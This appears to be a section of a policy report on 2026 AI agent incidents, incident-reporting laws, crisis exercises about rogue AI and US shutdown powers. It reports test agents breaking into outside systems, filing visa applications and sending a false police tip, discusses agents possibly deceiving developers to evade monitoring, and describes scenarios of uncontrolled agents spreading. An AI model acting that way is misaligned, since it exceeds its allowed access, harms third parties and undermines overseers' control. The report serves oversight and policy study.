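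Going by the 2026 dates, the government heard about the May application 130 to 160 days after the agent filed it, and about the August ones after 38 to 68 days. Press accounts don't give the date Anthropic discovered the applications, so it is impossible to separate the time it took to find them from the time it took to report them. Both periods are known for a similar case. On 18 July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, but the site's spam filter caught the message. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October.

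Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts in July, after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. It looked at cybersecurity tests first and later widened the search. If the 2026 dates are right, its agents filed 19 of the 20 applications after the review had begun. Reading old transcripts is a good way to find past incidents, but it doesn't prevent new ones while the same tests keep running.

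The federal government reacted faster than it had in July. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads, warned companies on 9 October that disclosure is "not optional" but named no penalty. Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

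### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

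California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident much more narrowly than the name suggests. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that the three states use identical definitions with four categories. Three categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

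In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

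Two bills in Congress would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report after they know or reasonably believe that a model has tried to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access. It also covers near misses in which only luck prevented harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), better known for its shutdown power, would allow 15 days. Reportable incidents would include ten deaths or $100 million in damage from conduct nobody intended, interference with a shutdown, and a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The bill exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

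| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Harm, or deception of the developer that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same definition | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
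| EU AI Act | In force | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Evasion of oversight, unauthorised access, dangerous capabilities, near misses | 7 days; faster if serious harm is imminent or under way | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Major harm, resistance to shutdown or unintended goals, outside testing | 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security |

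As introduced, a third bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, but no bill text had followed as of 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Whether the duties would have helped

Probably none of the duties in force required a report in any of the three cases.

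Arnold and Llerena apply the fourth category in the state laws to the Hugging Face breach and find it uncertain whether the breach meets each part. The agents may have been deceiving OpenAI, or they may just have been using every means they could find to solve the task. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy, since the breach injured nobody and cost little. The Medicare and visa cases seem to fit the category even less well, because neither caused the required harm and the accounts of them describe no deception of the developer.

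European law has a different gap. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the hacking in July. It could argue that this was a laboratory test, and the AI Office could answer that the test was taking place in real-world conditions by the time it reached Hugging Face. Even then, the office would have to show one of the listed harms.

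The same problem arises with the Kill Switch Act. Its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had arguably left. But the Act does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would use that to claim the exemption. Anthropic's agents were also being tested when they filed the visa applications, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing training and evaluation runs. An exemption for testing could therefore cover many of the incidents that governments most needed to hear about in 2026.

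The AI Incident Reporting Act is the most likely to cover these cases. It exempts behaviour in a test only if the test was designed to produce that behaviour, the model is not in public use, and the behaviour does not suggest similar conduct after release. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill on assigned targets, so attacks on other companies would be hard to fit within the exemption. The Medicare break-in would probably also count, as unauthorised access. The visa forms are a doubtful case, since the agents used a public website in roughly the normal way.

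The table below compares what happened with the dates on which the company would have reported if each deadline had applied and it had waited until the last permitted day. For the visa applications, the table uses the Philadelphia tip as a stand-in, because the tip's date of discovery is known.

| Deadline | Hugging Face: OpenAI aware 20 July, White House briefed by 23 July | Medicare: OpenAI aware by 12 August, agency emailed 10 September | Philadelphia: Anthropic aware 28 September, police told 7 October |
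|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 23 July, no gain | 15 August, 26 days earlier | 1 October, 6 days earlier |
| 5 days | 25 July, 2 days later | 17 August, 24 days earlier | 3 October, 4 days earlier |
| 7 days | 27 July, 4 days later | 19 August, 22 days earlier | 5 October, 2 days earlier |
| 15 days | 4 August, 12 days later | 27 August, 14 days earlier | 13 October, 6 days later |

In two of the three cases, the voluntary notice came sooner than a 15-day limit would have required. The limit would have brought earlier notice in the Medicare case, but even a report on the day OpenAI recorded the break-in would have come 54 days after the break-in. The notice would also have gone to the government of California, New York, the EU or the United States. None of these laws and bills requires a developer to tell the owner of the computers its agent has entered, or a government elsewhere, so the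 Australian government would have had to rely on another government to pass on the news. The EU's AI Act permits this where a confidentiality agreement exists, but Arnold and Llerena note that some American state laws restrict the sharing of what companies report about internal use of their models.

The reporting deadline would have been earlier if it ran from the warning signs. By 5 July OpenAI's responders had evidence that agents had seized administrator control of an internal service. Counting from that date, the AI Incident Reporting Act would have required a report by 12 July, in the middle of the breach. If the alert of 27 June already gave OpenAI reason to believe that agents were seeking unauthorised access, the deadline was 4 July, a week before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is the only reading under which any of these duties would have required a report to a government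 before the attack. OpenAI's own staff had seen the alert and decided to let the test continue, so the report would have worked as a warning only if an official had seen more in it than they saw in the alert.

### The risk of too many reports

A reporting duty broad enough to cover the alert of 27 June would also cover many other events. Agents in training constantly try things they should not, so officials would receive too many reports, as they would with a severity trigger set too low. The Medicare case gives this objection some support. Services Australia overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half because it arrived in an inbox that anyone could write to and that staff checked once a day.

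Arnold and Llerena answer that the burden depends on how much each report must contain and how quickly it is due. Only a small number of severe incidents need a rapid response. For those, a company could send a brief notice first and the details once it has dealt with the problem. It could report other incidents periodically, in anonymous and aggregated form. A regulator with the power to amend the rules could stop requiring reports of a type of incident once it was well understood. They also want the reporting threshold to depend on how much the government would learn about the risks from a report, because if the law requires reports only after mass casualties, most will describe incidents already covered in the news.

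Periodic reports are a good way to handle the volume of incidents, but they would not have helped in July. A quarterly summary covering the alert of 27 June would have reached the government at about the time of the breach or after it, and the alert would have been one entry among many. The rule needs a quick way to identify the few minor events that deserve a notice within days. One possible test is whether an agent has got out of the environment its operator put it in, or into a computer that belongs to someone else. An engineer can usually tell whether this has happened without determining what the agent intended or how much damage it did. The OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May could have applied this test then.

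A small office with a staffed inbox could probably handle these notices. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. Eighty short notices a year would be fewer than two a week. The count would rise as companies ran more agents and searched their logs more thoroughly, and the office would have to grow with it.

Companies may still hold back for fear of what a government will do with their reports. OpenAI published its account of the missed warnings in August, and in November California sued it, alleging among other things that it had ignored or missed such signs. The AI Incident Reporting Act would keep a developer's report out of court proceedings against it, and would bar governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still act on the report to deal with a danger, or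 sue over the incident using evidence they had obtained independently. This considerable concession to the industry is probably worth making for a report that arrives within days, but it is much harder to justify for one that arrives after the government has read about the incident in the press.

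## Crisis decisions when the cause is unknown

A government may learn of an incident quickly but have to act before anyone knows whether a foreign state, a criminal, a faulty update or an AI system caused it. Attribution, or establishing who or what caused an attack or failure, can take weeks.

### Who decides, and from which options

In the United States, the president decides, usually on the advice of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council. Its members are cabinet secretaries and the most senior military and intelligence officials. The national security adviser convenes it, and the president does not normally attend. Staff in the departments draft options, a committee of deputies compares them and drops the weaker ones, and the principals recommend one to the president.

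Britain's equivalent is COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs it, and the other members vary with the emergency. Officials first combine reports from departments and the emergency services into one agreed account of the situation, so that ministers work from the same facts. COBR has no legal powers of its own, and each minister carries out its decisions through their own department.

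Both systems have a weakness when the cause of a crisis is unclear. Defence officials draft military options and diplomats draft diplomatic ones, and most of these assume there is a culprit. If no department has considered a runaway AI system, the head of government will not see an option for dealing with one.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise put this problem to a simulated Principals Committee. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. A facilitator played the national security adviser, while the players discussed options that their imaginary staff had prepared and agreed on advice for the president. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technology much as they were when the exercise was run.

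In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and a fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks worldwide. Nobody told the players who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

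In the first turn of every run, players tried to work out who or what was responsible, because their preferred response depended on it. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

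The players thought they could choose only one of these responses. A president who sends forces towards the Taiwan Strait can hardly also ask Beijing for close cooperation on computer networks. Mobilising by mistake would also be hard to undo, since China would probably mobilise too and then distrust any request for help. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI are easier to reconcile, because both involve working with China. They differ mainly in speed, because a coalition takes time to build and a rogue AI would be spreading in the meantime.

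Players also wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate and whether more attacks were coming. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. This is dangerous because a government that cannot identify an attacker will seldom be able to predict the attacker's next move either, so it will feel the most pressure to use force when it knows least about whom to target.

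In the second turn, after learning the cause, every group wanted to strike back at the agents, but nobody was sure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They worried that hostile states would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter those states. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. All four groups wanted a channel to China set up in advance.

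### Acting without attribution

Players also named three no-regret measures they could take without knowing the cause: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and drawing up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Some of these measures are riskier than others. Drawing up a plan carries almost no risk, but officials will regret isolating a data centre if the cause turns out to be a faulty update somewhere else. Strengthening military communications could look to China like preparation for war, particularly if American officials were publicly blaming China at the time. A plan should therefore record what harm each measure would do if the cause turned out to be harmless, and whether another state could mistake the measure for a threat.

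The players found it harder to agree on what to tell the public, which two of the four groups discussed. In the first turn, these groups mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would limit their choices. In the second, they considered what citizens might do on their own. Some players argued that the threat could justify a kind of civil defence, in which people might even destroy machines that the agents could use. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis, and could make the damage worse. Neither group reached a consensus on the role of civilians.

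The objection is the stronger argument, at least until officials know which machines are dangerous. A citizen cannot tell a compromised delivery robot from one bringing medicine to a neighbour, and destroying a machine cannot be undone if the warning was wrong. Asking people to keep away from a machine, and to switch it off if they own it, is less risky and easier to reverse.

### How much weight the exercise can bear

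The report's table lists 50 participants, only 17 of whom were current or former officials, including seven principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The mix varied widely between groups. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, compared with only one of the 12 in the third. Smith and colleagues sometimes state how many groups raised a point, but not which ones, so readers cannot tell whether officials reacted differently from analysts. They also did not count how many players preferred each response.

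The researchers wrote the scenario to explore loss of control, so the exercise is poor evidence of how likely officials are to suspect an AI system in a real crisis. The summary of the first turn already mentions shutting down digital systems "to contain AI agents". The second turn, set a week after the attack, gave the players a certainty about the cause that a real committee might never get.

The call for faster attribution also needs some caution, because people in an exercise tend to ask for whatever its designers have withheld. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), RAND reported on ten runs of a similar exercise with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Those players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A better test would give some groups rapid attribution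 and compare their decisions with those of groups without it. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which players have that capability.

### Exercises in Europe and Canada

RAND held larger exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, for a total of 45 to 60. The exercises again had two turns, but the players knew the cause from the start. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

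Participants were slow to decide even though they knew the source of the attacks. They debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a routine operational problem. They could not independently assess FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on its developer, whose assessment might be biased. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the state had backed a dangerous product and accepting the economic cost. An American president could face a similar conflict of interest if a company that supplied the armed forces lost control of its AI agents.

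The European players found that specific, practical information for those most at risk was more useful than broad warnings or silence. This could partly resolve the American players' disagreement, because a government can tell the operators of a particular kind of water pump to switch to manual control without first deciding what to ask of the whole population.

Canada's event came earlier and was not a crisis simulation. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures for 2030 that the participants discussed:

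- AI progress stalls, and misuse is the main danger.
- AI advances without matching humans across the board, and people gradually hand over decisions to it.
- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligent AI, with a risk of very fast wars.
- One actor alone controls such a system and could use it for global tyranny.
- Nobody can control the superintelligent systems that exist.

The report recommends a different response for each future. If progress stalls, governments should promote the use of AI and strengthen cyber defences. For uncontrollable superintelligence, it recommends international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it, which doesn't help a committee that meets after someone has built it. The American players did have to choose a response at that point, though many doubted that any would work.

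Participants in the Ottawa workshop did not have to decide what to do within hours, so it is weak evidence about crisis decisions. It is mainly useful for helping people who write emergency plans think of dangers they may have missed. It covered several kinds of AI danger, whereas each RAND exercise explored one. Its report draws on background literature and does not necessarily represent every participant's view.

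### What the probabilities change

A worked example with invented numbers can show when it is worth waiting to identify the cause. Suppose that power and hospital systems fail in several cities, and officials consider three possible causes: an attack by a hostile state, a rogue AI or a faulty software update. The table gives the total loss in billions of dollars for each cause under each of the officials' four options, including the harm done by the response.

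| Option | Hostile state | Rogue AI | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against the state | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Lock down networks together with other states | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Take no-regret measures only | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Undo the update and restart everything | 80 | 90 | 2 |

Officials calculate an option's expected loss by multiplying its loss under each possible cause by the probability of that cause, then adding the results. If they put the chance of a hostile state at 30%, a rogue AI at 20% and a faulty update at 50%, the no-regret measures have an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 10, or $30 billion. The next table shows the expected losses for four sets of probabilities, with the lowest loss in bold.

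| Chance of state / AI / update | Mobilise | Lock down | No-regret only | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 20% / 50% | 46 | 40 | **30** | 43 |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | **38** | 56 | 46 | 74 |
| 20% / 70% / 10% | 78 | **31** | 46 | 79 |
| 5% / 5% / 90% | 42 | 32 | 14 | **10** |

Each option is the best choice for one of these sets. No-regret measures do well when officials are very unsure of the cause, but they are never the best response to a cause that officials know for certain. If the chance of a faulty update is 10%, they are the best choice only when the chance that a hostile state is responsible is between 50% and 60%. A very cautious government might ignore the probabilities and choose the option with the lowest worst-case cost, which would again be the no-regret measures, since they never cost more than $50 billion.

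Suppose investigators ask for 24 hours to find the cause. Given the probabilities in the top row, the lowest expected loss officials can achieve without more information is $30 billion. If the investigators were certain to be right, officials could choose the best response to each cause, and the expected loss would fall to 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.5 × 2, or $11 billion. The investigators' answer would then be worth $19 billion.

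Real investigators make mistakes. If they name the right cause 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, and officials always follow their finding, the expected loss is $20.6 billion. The finding is then worth $9.4 billion, and officials should wait for it only if the delay costs less than that. If doing nothing for a day adds $12 billion in damage, they should not wait. But if they take the no-regret measures at once, and these cut the added damage to $4 billion, waiting leaves them $5.4 billion better off. In this example, the main benefit of no-regret measures is that they make waiting for attribution worthwhile.

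A single average for the harm caused by delay can be misleading, however. A faulty update may do little more damage overnight, but an AI system that is copying itself could be far harder to contain the next day. Waiting therefore does the most harm in the case that officials may find hardest to recognise. They also have no record of past catastrophes to help them estimate the chance of a rogue AI, so they should use such a table to see how far an estimate would have to shift before the decision changed.

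### The American outages of November 2026

American officials faced a real problem of this kind in November 2026. *Tech outages* in The New Indian Express lists failures from 12 to 17 November that hit Microsoft's email and office software, air traffic control, the payroll company Workday, the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA).

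The most serious disruption began at about 3.30pm on Friday 13 November, when radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide, and traffic resumed at 8.15pm. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

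The FAA did not need to know the cause to decide that flying was unsafe. It also switched off one function on the routers where the trouble started, and on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Both steps would have been right whether a hacker, an AI agent or a technician was responsible. Stopping flights was far more expensive than changing the routers, and only a safety regulator with clear authority could have ordered it so quickly.

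Meanwhile, the White House activated its Situation Room and the FBI sent people to FAA facilities. Ma (2026), in *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*, reported that the FBI's director, the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department joined a conference call because they feared an attack by another country. By Saturday the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, could announce that everyone had concluded the problem was "not a cyber issue".

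Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave two reasons for this confidence. Officials had seen no online chatter about a hacking attempt, and the network had recovered once the FAA isolated the site where the trouble began. The lack of chatter would be poor evidence against a rogue AI, which has no need to discuss its plans where intelligence agencies might see them. The agents in the July breach, for example, left each other messages inside OpenAI's systems. The recovery is better evidence, but mainly of where the problem started, because an intruder who had got in through that site would also have lost access when the FAA cut it off.

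The full explanation took longer. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reported that on 30 November the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blamed two incompatible types of router and said that a switch from copper wire to fibre had made the conflict worse. The next day, Bedford told Congress that a bad installation was to blame. Technicians had tried and failed to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. On 13 November a flaw in the fibre line caused trouble again, and one of the technicians forced the installation through. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reported that this overwhelmed the network with messages.

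Officials ruled out an attack within a day but needed 18 days to explain the failure in detail. The early answer may be enough for an emergency committee. In the worked example, officials could choose to restart everything once they were 90% sure that a faulty update was the cause, without knowing which technician or router was at fault.

### What officials told Congress

Three officials testified about the outages before the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, not from "a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said his cyber specialists had been involved from the beginning and had found no sign of malicious activity. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he saw nothing to suggest the outages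 were related and that his department had contacted private companies while reviewing them, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*.

Mullin was also "98% confident" that adversaries had not hacked American systems, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. That figure covered only adversaries, so the 98% could include a rogue AI as well as a faulty update. In the worked example, when the chance of a hostile state is 2%, restarting everything is the better choice if the chance of a rogue AI is below about 15%. Above that, the no-regret measures are better. Clayton's explanation was more useful because it named a specific cause, maintenance, which ruled out any kind of attacker.

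Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat, asked Clayton whether the NSA's own software upgrades had caused its outage. Clayton replied that there was no indication of outside actors and described how routine maintenance works. Goldman said the cause had to be either external or internal, and accused Clayton of not answering. His objection was fair, because finding no sign of an intruder does not identify the fault. Yet the day before, Clayton had publicly linked the outage to repairs of PHP, a programming language used by most websites, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

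The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, found so many outages within a few days "too coincidental". He wanted a red team, a group assigned to argue against the accepted view, to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, an opinion newsletter, reported that Senator Jack Reed called for an independent investigation of the ground stop. A red team takes little effort to set up and is a useful safeguard for a committee that reached its conclusion in a day, but it would work best before the announcement, when officials have no public position to defend.

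But the criticism did not simply follow party lines. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed with Clayton that there was no sign of an attack, according to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*. The research firm Forrester also found ordinary failures in very complex systems, according to ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages*.

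Warner added that AI was finding software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed, which pressured companies and agencies to patch them all at once. In FOX 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*, Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that some companies were installing patches too quickly and breaking their own systems. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes the trouble at the banks and the NSA to such patches. It argues that AI may have prevented worse problems by finding the flaws before attackers could use them.

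If this is right, Secretary of State Marco Rubio went too far when he called the outages "completely unrelated". Hurried repairs could have caused several of them without any coordination. The air traffic failure was an exception, because it began with a planned replacement of old copper lines. The evidence against an attack is therefore stronger than the evidence that every outage was independent, and officials would have done better to present the two findings separately.

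### Reassuring the public

The administration's messages did little to calm people. President Trump called the situation "fine", while some of his own allies in Congress demanded more answers, according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). Mullin had flown to a college football game the day after the ground stop, while travellers were still stuck at airports. He told the committee that cancelling the trip might have made people doubt it was safe to fly. On the morning of that hearing, Vice President JD Vance pulled out of a New York conference less than half an hour before he was due on stage, and stayed in Washington for meetings about the outages.

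The public could reasonably take Mullin's trip as a sign that nothing was wrong, but Vance's cancellation suggested otherwise. Tangermann (2026) reported in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* that shoppers began panic-buying. A false rumour spread that the country faced a 90-day blackout. Fakti.bg's *Vance Skips Key New York Meeting Due to Series of Technology Outages* connects the number to a Pentagon plan for major bases to keep running for at least 90 days without civilian infrastructure. Others suspected Russia, Iran or rogue AI agents. If officials deny only that hackers or foreign states were involved, they leave the suspicion about AI agents unanswered, so they should address it directly and explain how they checked it.

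At the hearing, Mullin suggested that companies notify customers before taking systems offline for large repairs, though he did not intend to pressure them to do it. Such notices would fit the European players' preference for specific information and help investigators. When an outage began, officials could first check whether announced maintenance explained it. If nobody had announced any, they would have an early reason to look for a more serious cause.

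## Legal power to order a shutdown in the United States

If officials decide that an AI system must be shut down, a telephone call to its owner may be enough, because the company will often want it off too. They need a legal power when the company disputes the danger or wants an order to show the customers it will cut off. A president cannot issue such an order on the basis of urgency alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority. Declaring a national emergency does not remove this limit, because it only activates powers that specific statutes already contain.

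Congress has not passed a statute for stopping a dangerous AI system, so government lawyers would have to use one written for another purpose. Suppose an American company runs its own model in its own American data centre. Officials believe the model is out of control, but the company disagrees and leaves it on. No foreign state or hacker is involved.

### The statutes already in force

| Statute | Who acts, and on what finding | What they may order | In the test case |
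|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | The president, after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction to stop dealing in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Probably no use without a foreign link |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president, or a department acting for him, on finding the order necessary or appropriate for national defence | Companies to put government contracts first, or to use materials, services and facilities as the government directs | Arguable |
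| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | The president, by proclaiming a national emergency (for radio) or a war or threat of war (for wire networks) | Operators to close stations and network facilities or hand over control of them | Could cut the model's outside links, but by wire only in war or threat of war |
| Stafford Act (1988) | The president, usually at a governor's request, on finding that states need federal help | Federal agencies to provide money, staff and supplies | No use |
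| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | The Commerce Department, on national security or foreign policy grounds | Exporters to get a licence before they send controlled items abroad or release controlled technology to foreigners | Could restrict foreigners' access, but not the company's own use |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the usual basis for American sanctions, and a president can use it to freeze property within a day. But the Act requires a foreign interest in the property and a threat that comes in substantial part from abroad. Government lawyers could try to meet the first requirement by pointing to an AI company's foreign shareholders or customers, because the Treasury interprets a foreign "interest" very broadly. The second would be hard to meet if the fault arose in the United States, but easier if the model had copied itself to foreign servers. The Act also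 protects the exchange of informational materials, such as publications and films. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly on this ground, and an AI company whose model produces text would surely make the same argument. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in February 2026, when it held that a president cannot use it to impose tariffs.

The Defense Production Act is more promising because it applies to purely domestic companies and counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a directive can require a company to stop producing an item or prohibit the use of particular facilities. The government could perhaps direct an AI company to give all its computing capacity to hospitals or cyber defence, leaving none for the model. The company would argue that Congress meant the Act to steer scarce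 resources towards defence, and that an order whose real purpose is to stop a product is safety regulation. Courts have not settled whether the Act can be used this way against an AI model.

The Act's power to demand information has been more useful so far. In 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In an emergency, officials could use the same power to ask which data centres hold copies of a model. The Act also protects companies that obey an order under it from claims for damages. But most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so emergency planners have to check that they are in force.

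Section 706 sets a low threshold for radio, which today includes mobile phone and satellite links. The threshold for wires is much higher. The president must proclaim a state or threat of war, which one company's faulty model could hardly justify. It is also unclear whether a data centre is a "facility or station for wire communication". That description fits the routers that connect the building to the internet better than the processors that run the model. At most, then, the president could cut the model off from the internet, but it would keep running in the data centre.

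The Stafford Act funds disaster relief, but a president could not use it to make a company do anything. Apart from natural catastrophes, its definition of a major disaster includes only fires, floods and explosions, so a software failure that blacked out a city would not obviously qualify. A president could still declare an "emergency", which the Act defines more loosely, and send generators.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

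In June 2026 an export control had the effect of a shutdown order. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards against misuse in fields such as cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter from the government at 5.21pm on Friday 12 June. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence to provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located. This included foreign staff at Anthropic's American offices. The company could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched off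 both models for everyone that night.

The government's concern was misuse, not a loss of control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that other companies' public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He did not publish the evaluation, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right.

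On 26 June, Lutnick exempted listed organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). S&P Global called the reversal partial, but Anthropic was able to restore both models.

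Some of the directive's legal basis was familiar. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has also long counted as an export. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no precedent for a letter that covered every foreigner in the world.

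Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows controls on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm questioned applying the order to a model, because Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also found a provision about particular countries an odd basis for a worldwide requirement. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if the software itself stays where it is.

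That last point is the most serious, because Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive the weights. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power. But the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers a model's answers if they would help someone carry out a cyberattack. On that theory, Commerce could restrict dangerous answers, but it could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block them.

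The courts may never decide whether the export controls were lawful. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) describes a challenge by a software company that had built its platform on Fable 5. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies, so the company has to show that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Commerce has also lifted the controls, which leaves less for a court to remedy.

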